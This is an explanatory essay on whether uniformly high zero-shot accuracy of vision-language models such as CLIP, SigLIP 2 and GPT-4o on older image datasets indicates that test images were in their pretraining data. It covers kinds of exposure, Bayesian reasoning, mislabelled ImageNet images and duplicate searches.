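# Inferring pretraining-data exposure from uniformly high zero-shot accuracy on well-known image datasets

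## What is a zero-shot score, and what can it mean for a model to have "seen" a dataset?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "beagle" or "suspension bridge". Researchers long built classifiers by training them on labelled pictures from one dataset and then scoring them on other pictures from the same dataset. Vision-language models learn from images together with text. Their developers instead train them on a very large collection gathered mostly from the web (the pretraining data) and then score them on datasets whose labelled examples nobody deliberately used in training. A model's zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images it gets right on such datasets.

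*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's model CLIP and reported a zero-shot score of 99.3% on STL-10, a ten-class set of small object photographs that had been public since 2011. CLIP may have learned what ships and horses look like so well that it recognises new ones almost without fail. Or its pretraining data may have contained the test pictures, or material close enough to them to make the test easy. The general term for this second possibility is exposure. It covers several different situations, and telling them apart requires some idea of where the score comes from.

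### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

OpenAI's researchers collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the web. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and the researchers then added other terms, including every missing entry from WordNet, a lexical database of English. ImageNet, the best-known dataset in the field, takes its classes from WordNet, so the researchers were searching for ImageNet's classes by name.

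CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. At each training step, CLIP receives 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image embedding and every text embedding in the batch. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. N pairs give N² similarities, and training raises the N that belong to true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. The only training signal is which text came with which image, and nobody supplies class labels.

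Classification reuses this matching skill:

1. Put each class name into a prompt, by default "A photo of a {label}."
2. Run each prompt through the text network, which gives one embedding *t* per class.
3. Run the test image through the image network, which gives an embedding *v*.
4. Choose the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

In symbols, the predicted class is

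$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos(v, t_k), \qquad \cos(v, t_k) = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_k \rVert}$$

and if one wants probabilities, a softmax supplies them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(v, t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(v, t_j)}}$$

Here *s* is a scaling factor that CLIP learns in training, with a cap at 100.

In an invented example with three classes, a photograph of a boxer dog has similarities of 0.27 to "boxer", 0.24 to "beagle" and 0.18 to "Persian cat". With *s* = 100, the exponents are 27, 24 and 18, and the probabilities are about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.01%. CLIP predicts "boxer", so the image counts as correct. It would also count as correct if the similarities had been 0.241 for "boxer" and 0.240 for "beagle", because accuracy depends only on which class comes first.

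The example also shows how much the result depends on the class name. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" to the prompt helped on pet photographs. On ImageNet, the default prompt raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging 80 different prompts added another 3.5. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% there, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Visual N-Grams, an earlier attempt at the same kind of zero-shot test, had reached 11.5%.

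But CLIP gets only the name, with no example picture or definition. If the text network has no useful association with the word "jacamar", a prompt containing it will not pick out the bird. This kind of classifier can usually work only if the pretraining data already connected the name with what the thing looks like.

### The same test for a model that answers in words

A multimodal large language model such as GPT-4o outputs text rather than a similarity score for each class, so testers have to turn the task into a question, which they do in different ways. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used a typical closed-list prompt for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The prompt begins with "You are an ImageNet classifier", lists the 1,000 class names, and requires the model to answer with exactly one of them.

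A model's zero-shot score can depend heavily on the answer options it is given. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 625 ImageNet pictures in several formats. It scored 99.6% when it had to pick the official label from four options, with the three wrong ones drawn at random. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes.

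GPT-4o scored 99.6% because the four-option question was easy. Some of ImageNet's official labels are wrong, and for 36 of the 625 pictures, annotators working with Kisel and colleagues had settled on a single label that differed from the official one. GPT-4o still chose the official label on practically all of these, presumably because the three random classes fitted even worse. When the testers put both labels among the options, it chose the annotators' label about half the time. A model answering from memorised labels should have kept choosing the official one, though 36 pictures is a small sample.

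The way testers handle answers can change the score almost as much. LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, answered with a name outside the list of 1,000 about 27% of the time. If testers mark those answers wrong, it gets 43.4% on the larger set of 31,250 pictures. If they use a text encoder to map each of those answers to the nearest class name, it gets 52.7%. If they drop the list, let the model name the object in each picture freely and then do the same mapping, it gets 62.0%. Interpreting a high score, or comparing it with CLIP's, therefore requires knowing which of these tests produced it.

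### The usual datasets and how they get into the training data

The same few datasets appear in nearly every evaluation. The last column gives the zero-shot scores that Radford and colleagues reported for one large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14).

| Dataset | Year | Classes | Source of the images | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2004 | 101 object categories | Google Images | 92.6% |
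| Flowers-102 | 2008 | 102 kinds of flower | Mostly the web, plus some of the creators' own photographs | 78.7% |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 1,000 in the usual version | Image search engines and Flickr | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 10 | TinyImages, a collection of web thumbnails | 96.2% |
| Oxford Pets | 2012 | 37 breeds of cat and dog | Pet owners' websites, Flickr, Google Images | 93.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 2013 | 196 models | Flickr, Google, Bing | 77.3% |
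| Food-101 | 2014 | 101 dishes | Foodspotting, a site for sharing food photographs | 92.9% |

All of them had been public for more than six years when CLIP appeared, and all of their images came largely or wholly from the web. Caltech-101, the oldest, was collected in September 2003, according to Li, Andreetto and Ranzato (2022) in the repository entry *Caltech 101*. *Caltech 256*, the entry for its successor, describes the method, which was to choose a list of categories, download examples from Google Images, and discard by hand any that did not fit.

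Test images can enter a web-scale training set in at least two ways. First, a crawl can collect them from the web pages where they were originally posted. A beagle photograph in Oxford Pets may still be on the site where the dog's owner posted it, along with whatever the owner wrote underneath. Second, people repost images from popular datasets in code repositories, tutorials, slides and the figures of papers. These copies are more likely than the original pages to include the class name.

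The third is a parent collection shared by the test and the pretraining data. Country211 tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken. Radford and colleagues built it from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr material, and CLIP's pretraining data included a filtered part of the same collection. None of this requires cheating or even carelessness. It also doesn't establish that the copies raised the score. CLIP's developers audited their own overlap and concluded that it had only a small effect on accuracy.

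### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Part of the confusion about exposure comes from the word "zero-shot" itself, which changed its meaning around the time of CLIP.

In the older sense of "zero-shot", the test *classes* are new to the model. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) requires that training and test classes be disjoint. A standard exercise uses Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animals described by 85 attributes, such as colour and habitat. The model trains on pictures of 40 animals and learns how attributes relate to appearance. It then sorts pictures of the other 10 using only their attribute lists. If it succeeds, it has recognised an animal from a description.

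In the newer sense, which Radford and colleagues acknowledge is broader, "zero-shot" refers to generalisation to datasets the model did not train on. CLIP may have trained on many captioned photos of beagles before it is tested on Oxford Pets, and its score still counts as zero-shot. Radford and colleagues also concede that a general-purpose collection like CIFAR-10 tests how well a model handles a change in the kind of picture more than its ability to learn a new task.

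Zero-shot tests in the older sense were not immune to exposure. By 2017 nearly everyone in the field used image features from a network already trained on labelled images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which included some of the supposedly unseen test classes. Xian and colleagues checked the standard test classes against the ImageNet list and found 6 of the 10 test animals in Animals with Attributes on it, including the giant panda and the hippopotamus. They also found 7 of 12 test classes in aPY (a small set of everyday objects and animals), 6 of 72 in the scene dataset SUN, and 1 of 50 in CUB, a dataset of bird species.

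They then drew new splits with no such overlap and ran 13 methods on both versions. On Animals with Attributes, every method lost between 8.7 and 27.6 points of accuracy. ALE, a well-known method, fell from 78.6% to 59.9%. On CUB, where only one class had overlapped, every method's accuracy changed by less than four points. So far, this is the pattern one would expect if class overlap had been raising the scores.

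On aPY, the small dataset, more than half the test classes had overlapped, yet 9 of the 13 methods did better on the clean split. A new split changes which classes are tested, and some classes are harder than others, so the drop on the animals mixes lost exposure with changed difficulty. Xian and colleagues also found that, within the old splits, accuracy was higher on the overlapping classes than on the rest. This is some evidence that exposure helped, though classes such as pandas may be easy even without it. The overlap can be confirmed by comparing two lists of class names, but its effect on accuracy is much less certain, and the 19 points for ALE are best taken as a rough indication.

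Video research had the same problem. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) proposed test classes that avoid the actions used in pretraining. It compared actions by appearance as well as by name, since two names can describe much the same movement.

A model like CLIP has no list of training classes to check, only captions. In *VL-Taboo*, Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues (2022) therefore counted class names in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs built to imitate CLIP's unpublished data. They searched for each name as a separate word, so that "catbird" would not count as a cat, and allowed for plurals and punctuation. Most ImageNet class names appeared between 100 and 100,000 times, or between one caption in four million and one in four thousand, so almost none of these classes is zero-shot in the older sense of the word.

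The number of times a label appears in captions is a crude measure of how often a model has seen the thing it names. "Crane" appears about 103,000 times, but OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, recognised none of ImageNet's pictures for that label. The word can mean a bird or a machine. "European gallinule, Porphyrio porphyrio" appears only 18 times, yet OpenCLIP recognised 70% of the pictures. A caption can contain a word when the picture doesn't show the thing, and a picture of the thing may be captioned with another name. How well a concept's frequency predicts accuracy is a separate question.

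Vogel and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP without class names in the prompts. It scored 90% on the 50 animals when the prompts included the names, but never above 47% when they gave only attributes ("a photo of an animal" followed by a list of its features). On 200 bird species, replacing the names with attributes lowered its accuracy from 61% to 7%. The attributes contained enough information in principle, since an ideal classifier using the longest lists would have scored over 99% on the animals and 91% on the birds.

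Some of that loss may come from the odd prompts, because web captions rarely consist of a string of adjectives. In a further experiment that has less of this problem, OpenCLIP had to choose between the right name with wrong attributes and a wrong name with the right attributes. It chose the right name more than 94% of the time on both datasets. CLIP-like models therefore rely mostly on the name when they classify an animal.

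### What "seen" can mean

"The model has seen this dataset" might mean any of the following.

| Kind of exposure | What the training data contained | Claim of generalisation it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Sample exposure, image only | The test image, without its class name | To new images, in part |
| Sample exposure, image with label | The test image together with its class name | To new images |
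| Sample exposure, near-duplicate | A crop, a resized copy or an almost identical shot | To new images, more so the closer the copy |
| Concept exposure | Other images or texts that feature the same class | To new classes |
| Domain exposure | Other images of the same style or from the same source | To new styles |
| Task-format exposure | The same kind of question, list of classes or labelling habits | None of these three; it undermines the claim to handle an unfamiliar task |

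Sample exposure is what most people have in mind when they say a test has leaked. Its effect depends partly on the text paired with the image. Radford and colleagues found that many captions of duplicated Country211 photographs did not mention the place, which is what the test asks for. A model that memorised such a pair would not have memorised the answer. This image-only exposure might still help the model because it has processed the picture before, but the model could not simply recall the label.

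Concept exposure is different in kind, and people tend to make too much of it. Every conventional classifier has complete concept exposure, because its developers trained it on labelled examples of exactly the classes in the test, and nobody considers that cheating. If CLIP was trained on thousands of captioned images of beagles and then recognises a beagle that wasn't in its training data, it has generalised to a new image in the ordinary sense, but it hasn't recognised a new class. The VL-Taboo counts therefore undermine "zero-shot" in the sense of recognising new classes, but not in the sense of generalising to new images.

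Domain exposure is easiest to notice when it is missing. CLIP scores 88% on MNIST, an old dataset of handwritten digits, which is worse than a simple statistical model fitted to the raw pixels of the training images (92.5%). CLIP must have seen digits before, since it reads digitally rendered text quite well. But Radford and colleagues searched the pretraining data and found almost no images that resemble MNIST's, so the score suffered because the style was unfamiliar. A high score on sketches or satellite photographs is therefore little evidence that a model can cope with new styles unless someone has checked how many such images it trained on.

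Task-format exposure is the least obvious of these. ImageNet has one class for "notebook computer" and another for "laptop", which Kisel and colleagues treat as interchangeable in their scoring because no picture could show which label is correct. If a model's training data included ImageNet's *training* images, rewritten as questions and answers, the model might learn which of the two names ImageNet tends to use for which sort of picture. That would raise its score on the test images even if none of them were in its training data, and an instruction that begins by naming ImageNet would make the model more likely to use what it had learned.

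If the training data contains a test image with its class name, it also contains the concept and the style. But a hundred captions about jacamars are no evidence that any particular test photograph of a jacamar was in the data. Arguments that a benchmark is "contaminated" often treat the weaker finding, that the concept or style was in the data, as if it were the stronger one, that the test images were. This mistake is easy to miss when "contaminated" is used for both.

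Test data can also affect a model's scores without appearing in its training data. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP against full validation sets during development, and that their main collection of 27 datasets was "undeniably co-adapted" with the model. Choices such as prompt wording can come to favour the familiar tests. This raises scores, as exposure does, but a search of the pretraining data would not detect it.

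## How strong is the inference from uniformly high accuracy to exposure?

Suppose a vision model trained on web data scores around 95% on Oxford Pets, Food-101, Stanford Cars and several other datasets of the same age. Many people would conclude that it must have trained on them. Written out, their argument runs:

1. The model scores close to the maximum on a group of image datasets, although nobody deliberately trained it on them.
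2. These datasets were on the web for years before the model's training cutoff (the date after which its developers added nothing to its training data).
3. A model exposed to the datasets would probably score this high.
4. A model not exposed to them would probably score lower.
5. So the model was probably exposed to them.

The paper introducing LAION-C, a recent set of artificially distorted images, makes much the same argument about an older benchmark. The first two premises are documented and the third is plausible, so the inference depends mostly on the fourth.

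The argument also has to use "exposed" in the same sense throughout, because it is easy to defend the fourth premise for concept exposure and then draw a conclusion about sample exposure. The premise is close to certain for concept exposure, but the conclusion is then unsurprising. A conclusion about sample exposure would be interesting, but it requires a version of the premise that is doubtful.

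### How far one score should move the odds

Bayes' theorem turns the argument into arithmetic. Let *E* stand for "the model was exposed" and *H* for "the model scores high". Then

$$\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(\neg E\mid H)} \;=\; \frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(H\mid \neg E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\neg E)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of exposure before seeing the score. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the high score with exposure divided by its probability without exposure. Their product is the odds of exposure after seeing the score.

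A high score is weaker evidence of exposure when the model is more capable. Suppose the prior odds are even, and a fairly weak model has a 0.9 chance of scoring high with exposure and a 0.1 chance without it. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a high score raises the probability of exposure from 50% to 90%. If a more capable model has the same 0.9 chance with exposure but a 0.6 chance without it, the ratio is 1.5, and the same score on the same test raises the probability only to 60%. These inputs are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

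For a capable model, a low score on an old dataset is stronger evidence against exposure than a high score is for it. The capable model would score low with probability 0.1 if exposed and 0.4 if not, so a low score reduces the probability of exposure from 50% to 20%.

The prior matters as much as the ratio. A prior of 20% rises to 69% with the weak model and to 27% with the capable one. For concept exposure to common things such as dogs and cars, the prior is so close to certainty that the score can add almost nothing.

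A ratio near 1 also means that we can't take the score as proof of ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes this point about language-model benchmarks. It accepts that not every high score comes from contamination, but argues that testers can rarely rule contamination out, which weakens the inference from score to capability. If exposed and unexposed models would both score high, a high score doesn't show which kind we have.

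The 0.9 for exposed models may also be too high. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested 15 text-generating vision-language models on ImageNet, Flowers-102, Oxford Pets and Food-101. One of them, Molmo, uses CLIP's image network, so it starts with whatever that network gained from any test images in CLIP's training data. CLIP averaged 86.7% on the four datasets, and Molmo averaged 68.4%. Qwen2-VL, the best of the 15, averaged 87.9%, which was 4.6 points below its own image network. Exposure in one part of a model evidently does not guarantee a high score from the whole model.

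### Why ten high scores are not ten pieces of evidence

If each high score had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of exposure and the scores were independent, ten of them would have a combined ratio of about 58, which would raise a 50% prior probability of exposure to 98%. This is roughly the intuition behind "it can't be good at *all* of them by chance".

A model's scores on different datasets aren't independent. An unexposed model good enough to score high on Pets is probably good enough to score high on Food-101 too. In the extreme case, 60% of unexposed models would score high on all ten datasets and the other 40% on none. An unexposed model is then as likely to score high on all ten as on any one. If 90% of exposed models also score high on all ten and the rest on none, the likelihood ratio for exposure is 1.5 whether we see one high score or ten. Real models fall somewhere between this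 extreme and full independence.

Radford and colleagues provide some evidence that a common cause can raise accuracy on many datasets without additional exposure. They trained five versions of CLIP on the same data, with a 44-fold range in computing power. Average error over 39 tests on 36 datasets fell smoothly as computing power rose, although results on single datasets were much noisier. The improvement can't have come from adding test images, because the training data did not change. A bigger network might also memorise more of what it sees, though, so the gain may not all have been generalisation.

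Exposure to different datasets also has common causes. A single crawl of popular websites will probably pick up parts of several datasets. Exposure to all ten is therefore more likely than it would be if the exposures were independent, which is another reason not to multiply the individual probabilities.

Uniformly high accuracy adds some evidence of exposure if the group includes datasets that would be hard for an unexposed model. Suppose an unexposed model has a 0.9 chance of a high score on an easy dataset and a 0.1 chance on a hard one, while an exposed model has a 0.9 chance on either. A high score then gives a likelihood ratio of 1 on the easy dataset, which is no evidence, and 9 on the hard one. If every model that scores high on the hard dataset also scores high on the easy one, the ratio for high scores on both is still about 9. Uniformly high accuracy is therefore roughly as strong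 evidence as the most surprising score in the group, and adding an easy dataset such as CIFAR-10 hardly strengthens it.

To know which results are surprising, we need a reference model that is known not to have been exposed to the test data. Its accuracy can show how hard the test is without exposure. If we don't have such a model, we tend to judge difficulty by how hard the test is for people or was for models ten years ago.

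### Are the scores uniformly high?

Scores published in 2025 and 2026 are less uniform than the argument assumes. *GoldiCLIP* (Mohan, Souri and colleagues, 2026) compares models on ten of the old datasets. Its table includes a CLIP model trained on 30 million images and SigLIP 2, a Google model of the same general type trained on 10 billion.

| Dataset | CLIP, 30 million images | SigLIP 2, 10 billion images | Difference |
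|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 94.8% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 object classes) | 66.9% | 76.9% | 10.0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.2% | 72.7% | 10.5 |
| ImageNet | 50.0% | 78.2% | 28.2 |
| Food-101 | 61.3% | 92.8% | 31.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 30.9% | 67.2% | 36.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 43.4% | 85.7% | 42.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 49.3% | 95.4% | 46.1 |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft variants) | 5.7% | 54.8% | 49.1 |
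| Stanford Cars | 19.3% | 93.4% | 74.1 |

The small-data model's accuracy varies widely across datasets. It does nearly as well as SigLIP 2 on CIFAR-10, whose classes include "ship" and "frog", but it is close to useless at naming aircraft. A score of 95% on CIFAR-10 therefore needs no special explanation, but 93% on Stanford Cars means that something in the larger collection enabled SigLIP 2 to tell 196 car models apart.

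SigLIP 2's richer training method isn't the main reason for the gap. The original SigLIP, trained with the same method at both data scales, went from 22.0% to 90.8% on Cars and from 53.3% to 94.2% on Pets, but only from 91.0% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10. Mohan and colleagues' own model, GoldiCLIP, was trained on the 30 million images with several added training signals and still scored only 34.5% on Cars and 6.6% on Aircraft.

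Mohan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Ten billion images cover more concepts than 30 million. They also suspect that the smaller collection's captions contribute, because other models rewrote them and they tend to be coarse. A model can't learn what an Audi TT looks like from the caption "a silver car parked by a kerb". Both reasons concern concept exposure, but a larger crawl should also contain more test images, so the table is consistent with sample exposure too. The smaller collection can't be assumed free of test images either, since about half of it comes from Flickr, where the creators of Pets, Cars and ImageNet found some of their pictures.

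Even SigLIP 2 gets only 54.8% on FGVC-Aircraft, which has been public for about as long as Stanford Cars. If a decade on the web were enough to push accuracy on a dataset towards 100%, accuracy on Aircraft should be close to that on Cars. The aircraft photographs may have spread less widely, or without useful captions, but that explanation is specific to one dataset and would need to be checked. It also abandons the general argument from age.

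Models that answer in words have tended to do even worse when they must choose from all the classes. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) measured ImageNet accuracy of 77.2% for GPT-4o, 74.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 62.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49.2% for Llama 3.2. OpenAI's o4-mini got 55.9%, though it does better when testers show it fewer images at a time. ImageNet is probably the most copied image dataset, so these results would be hard to explain if copies on the web automatically produced near-perfect recall.

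Near-perfect scores do appear in easier tests. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout averaged 100.0% on Flowers-102, 95.1% on Pets, 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 85.8% on DTD. The models chose between only two, three or four classes and were given one or five labelled examples of each, so the scores aren't zero-shot. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out leakage from pretraining. They also found that going from one example per class to five raised accuracy by 7.0 points, so the models got at least some of their answers from the examples.

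Much stronger models have come out since these tests. If they score higher on ImageNet and Aircraft, uniformly high accuracy will become more common, but an unexposed model will also be more likely to score high.

### Two results from the CLIP paper

Two of Radford and colleagues' results bear on what a model can do without exposure, and they support different conclusions.

CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, lower than a simple model fitted to raw pixels, and its training data contained almost no similar images. Telling ten digits apart is about as easy as image classification gets, so difficulty can't explain the result. Radford and colleagues take it as a sign that CLIP mostly avoids the problem of generalising to unfamiliar data and instead relies on a training set large enough to leave nothing unfamiliar, which they call a naive hope.

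CLIP's result on MNIST is probably the best single piece of support for the premise that an unexposed model would score lower. However, it supports the premise only for exposure to the domain of handwritten digits. It doesn't show how CLIP would have done if its pretraining data had contained thousands of handwritten digits from other sources and none from MNIST. The result also covers only one dataset and one model from 2021.

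The other result is on Oxford Pets. Five people labeled each of the 3,669 test pictures with one of the 37 breeds or "I don't know", with no examples and no internet search. They averaged 53.7%, while CLIP got 93.5%. They were clearly paying attention, since they reached 94% on STL-10, the set of everyday objects. After seeing one picture of each breed, they averaged 75.7%, and a second picture of each didn't change that. Almost all of the gain came from pictures they had been unsure about.

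The 40-point gap between CLIP and the human participants is very strong evidence of concept exposure. Nobody can work out a Leonberger's appearance from its name, so CLIP must have learned the connection from its training data. The participants could see the dog clearly but didn't know what a Leonberger was, so the gap is not good evidence that CLIP sees better than people do.

The gap is much weaker evidence about sample exposure. CLIP could have reached 93.5% by learning the breeds, such as the Leonberger, from other photographs. Radford and colleagues found that the breeds hardest for CLIP also tended to be hard for people. This slightly favours learning from other photographs, since there is no particular reason why a model recalling stored answers would struggle with the same breeds. The researchers suspect that mislabelled and unusual pictures cause part of the agreement, which would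 weaken this evidence but not eliminate it.

CLIP's uneven results on other datasets are consistent with this. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled examples per class a simple classifier, fitted to CLIP's image features, would need to match zero-shot CLIP. The estimates ranged from less than one to 184 across datasets, with a median of 5.4. On Flowers-102, zero-shot CLIP did worse than the classifier did with one labelled image per class. On judging the distance to the nearest car, a task unlikely to occur in web captions, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy could be close to random. Radford and colleagues suspect that CLIP's fine-grained scores vary so much mainly because its training data held more relevant material for some tasks than for others.

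### Other ways to get a high score

Before treating a high score as a sign of exposure, one should check whether the test was easy, the answer options gave away the correct answer, or the testers tuned the prompt.

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are clear examples of easy tasks. A model trained on 30 million images gets 92% on one, and people get 94% on the other. An unexposed model is nearly as likely as an exposed one to score in the nineties, so high scores on these two datasets should hardly count as evidence of exposure.

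**Weak distractors.** GPT-4o's accuracy on the same ImageNet pictures ranged from 74.7% to 99.6% when Kisel and colleagues changed the answer options. A difference in exposure can't explain the change, because the model and the pictures stayed the same. Someone who saw only the 99.6% could have mistaken it for evidence of exposure.

A multiple-choice test can be almost as hard as choosing among all the classes. Ghosh and colleagues gave each picture four wrong options, choosing the classes that another CLIP-type model found most similar to the image. CLIP's accuracy on Flowers-102 was 75.2% with all 102 classes and only 78.3% with five. Most of its mistakes are evidently confusions with a few similar flowers, which removing the other 97 options doesn't prevent. A score near 100% would be informative with distractors this similar, but it means very little with random ones.

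**Tuned prompts.** Radford and colleagues found that better prompt wording and averaging over several prompts added almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets, about as much as quadrupling the computing power. Ramachandran and colleagues tried several prompts for each model and kept the one that did best on a small validation set. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the reported score then comes from a prompt chosen because it worked. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) notes that the usual ImageNet evaluation also replaces the original class names with a set that gives higher accuracy.

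Prompt tuning is a serious rival explanation for the last few points of a score, but a poor one for most of it. A gain of five points can raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors and is enough to make a good score look suspicious. But a gain that size can't explain the difference between the small model's 19% on Stanford Cars and SigLIP 2's 93%.

The training recipe can also raise scores without any new images. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same data. During the captioning stage, they updated only the small network connecting the image and language parts in the first version, and updated the language model as well in the second. The first version scored 68.0% on their four datasets and the second scored 73.4%.

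### Wrong labels and the ceiling

"Close to the maximum" assumes that the maximum is 100%. On ImageNet it isn't, because many of the official labels are wrong or incomplete.

Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 of ImageNet's validation pictures, covering 625 of the 1,000 classes, and allowed more than one label per picture. About 38% of the pictures showed objects from several classes. In 4.3%, the annotators found none of the 1,000 classes. Another 9.5% had at least one correct label, but the official label was not among the correct ones.

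A correct answer can therefore match the official label on about 86% of the pictures, so a classifier that never made a mistake would score at most 86%, plus any lucky matches on pictures that show none of the classes. In practice it would score lower, since on a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse it might name the mouse when the official label is the keyboard.

Some seemingly unimpressive scores look very good against this ceiling. A large version of SigLIP 2 gets 84.1% on the official labels, but 92.6% on the images where the annotators settled on a single label that matched the official one. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* reports the same pattern for a group of newer zero-shot models, which get 83–85% on the original validation set and 91–93% on a cleaned version.

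Corrected labels raised most models' scores, but by very different amounts. PaliGemma 2, a small open model from Google, gained the most, rising 10.8 points from 37.1% to 47.9%. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points, and CLIP-type models gained 3.0 to 4.1. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, lost 0.1. Some of the gain is automatic, because Kisel and colleagues accept any answer on the 4.3% of pictures that have no valid label and any of several answers on pictures showing several objects. This leniency raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. However, EVA-02 was scored under the same rules, and its accuracy did not rise.

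### What agreement with wrong labels would reveal

Mislabelled pictures are a natural place to look for label exposure. A correct answer could come from recognising the object or from memorising the label, but recognition is a harder way to explain a model giving the official label when that label is wrong. The new labels were still unpublished when Kisel and colleagues ran their tests, so no model could have learned them.

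Their results let us calculate how often each model gave the official label on the 2,972 pictures where the annotators rejected that label and found a correct one.

| Model | Trained on ImageNet's labels? | Score on official labels | Gave the rejected official label | Gave a label the annotators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Yes | 90.1% | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Yes | 88.2% | 58% | 29% |
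| SigLIP 2 (largest tested) | Not deliberately | 84.1% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Not known | 76.4% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | Not known | 68.7% | 30% | 39% |

EVA-02 has the best score on the official labels but does worst in this group on images where those labels are wrong. On those images, it gives the official label, which annotators rejected, more than twice as often as a label they accepted. GPT-4o gives the two equally often, and Qwen3-VL gives an accepted label more often. Kisel and colleagues conclude that the models not trained on ImageNet's labels haven't overfitted to the official validation labels.

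SigLIP 2 does not seem to have memorised the validation set wholesale. If it had stored the official label of every picture, it should match the wrong labels about as reliably as the right ones, but it matches only 48% of the wrong ones. That figure could still reflect some memorisation, but it is hard to tell without knowing how many wrong labels a model that had never seen the pictures would match. Wrong labels are rarely random, because the original labeller may have mistaken one kind of dog for a similar one, and a model that has never seen the picture can make the same mistake for the same reason.

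Call the innocent rate of agreement *r*. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the labels and behaves innocently on the rest, its total agreement is

$$a = m + (1-m)\,r$$

For SigLIP 2, *a* is about 0.48. The memorised share is then 13% if *r* is 0.40, about 5% if *r* is 0.45, and zero if *r* is 0.48. The main obstacle is not knowing *r*, which probably varies with a model's ability and could only come from a reference model of similar strength. Sampling error matters less, since with almost 3,000 pictures it is only about one percentage point.

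The two models at the top of the table were trained on ImageNet's *training* pictures, so their agreement with wrong labels may come from task-format exposure alone. An experiment by Radford and colleagues suggests how much accuracy a model might gain by learning ImageNet's labelling habits. They fitted a classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training labels, which raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy on seven other collections of similar objects fell slightly. The one clear gain among them was on ImageNetV2, whose creators had closely followed ImageNet's original procedure. Learned labelling habits would produce this pattern, though Radford and colleagues say they have no confident explanation for it.

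High agreement with wrong labels would therefore be evidence of exposure to ImageNet's labels in some form, but it couldn't by itself distinguish memorised test answers from patterns learned on the training set. Low agreement would be evidence against memorised labels, but not against exposure to the images alone.

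## How much accuracy comes from test images that were in the training data?

A high score is weak evidence that the test images were in the training data, but anyone who has that data can search it for copies. The search gives the overlap, which is the share of test images that have a copy in the training data. Multiplying the overlap by the difference in the model's accuracy between the copied images and the rest gives an estimate of how many points of accuracy the copies added.

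For the well-known image datasets, that estimate has nearly always been below one percentage point. Both numbers are less certain than they look, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for copies of test images in the training data to explain a near-perfect score.

### How to search for duplicates

Comparing files byte by byte would miss most copies, because websites resize, crop and recompress pictures. Researchers therefore usually compare embeddings:

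1. Run every training image and every test image through an image network to get its embedding.
2. For each test image, find its nearest neighbour, the training image with the most similar embedding.
3. Flag the test image if the similarity is above a threshold.
4. Look at flagged pairs by hand, and move the threshold if too many of them are wrong.

Duplicate detection depends heavily on the network used to compare images. Radford and colleagues first tried CLIP's own embeddings, but these gave almost perfect similarity scores to different pictures that people would describe in the same words, such as two footballs or two flowers of one species. They also gave surprisingly low scores to some real copies, especially pictures of fur or stripes that had been resized by different methods. So Radford and colleagues trained a separate network on about 30 million images from CLIP's pretraining data.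 They cropped, stretched, rotated, compressed and recoloured each image, and trained the network to match it with its altered version and with nothing else in the batch.

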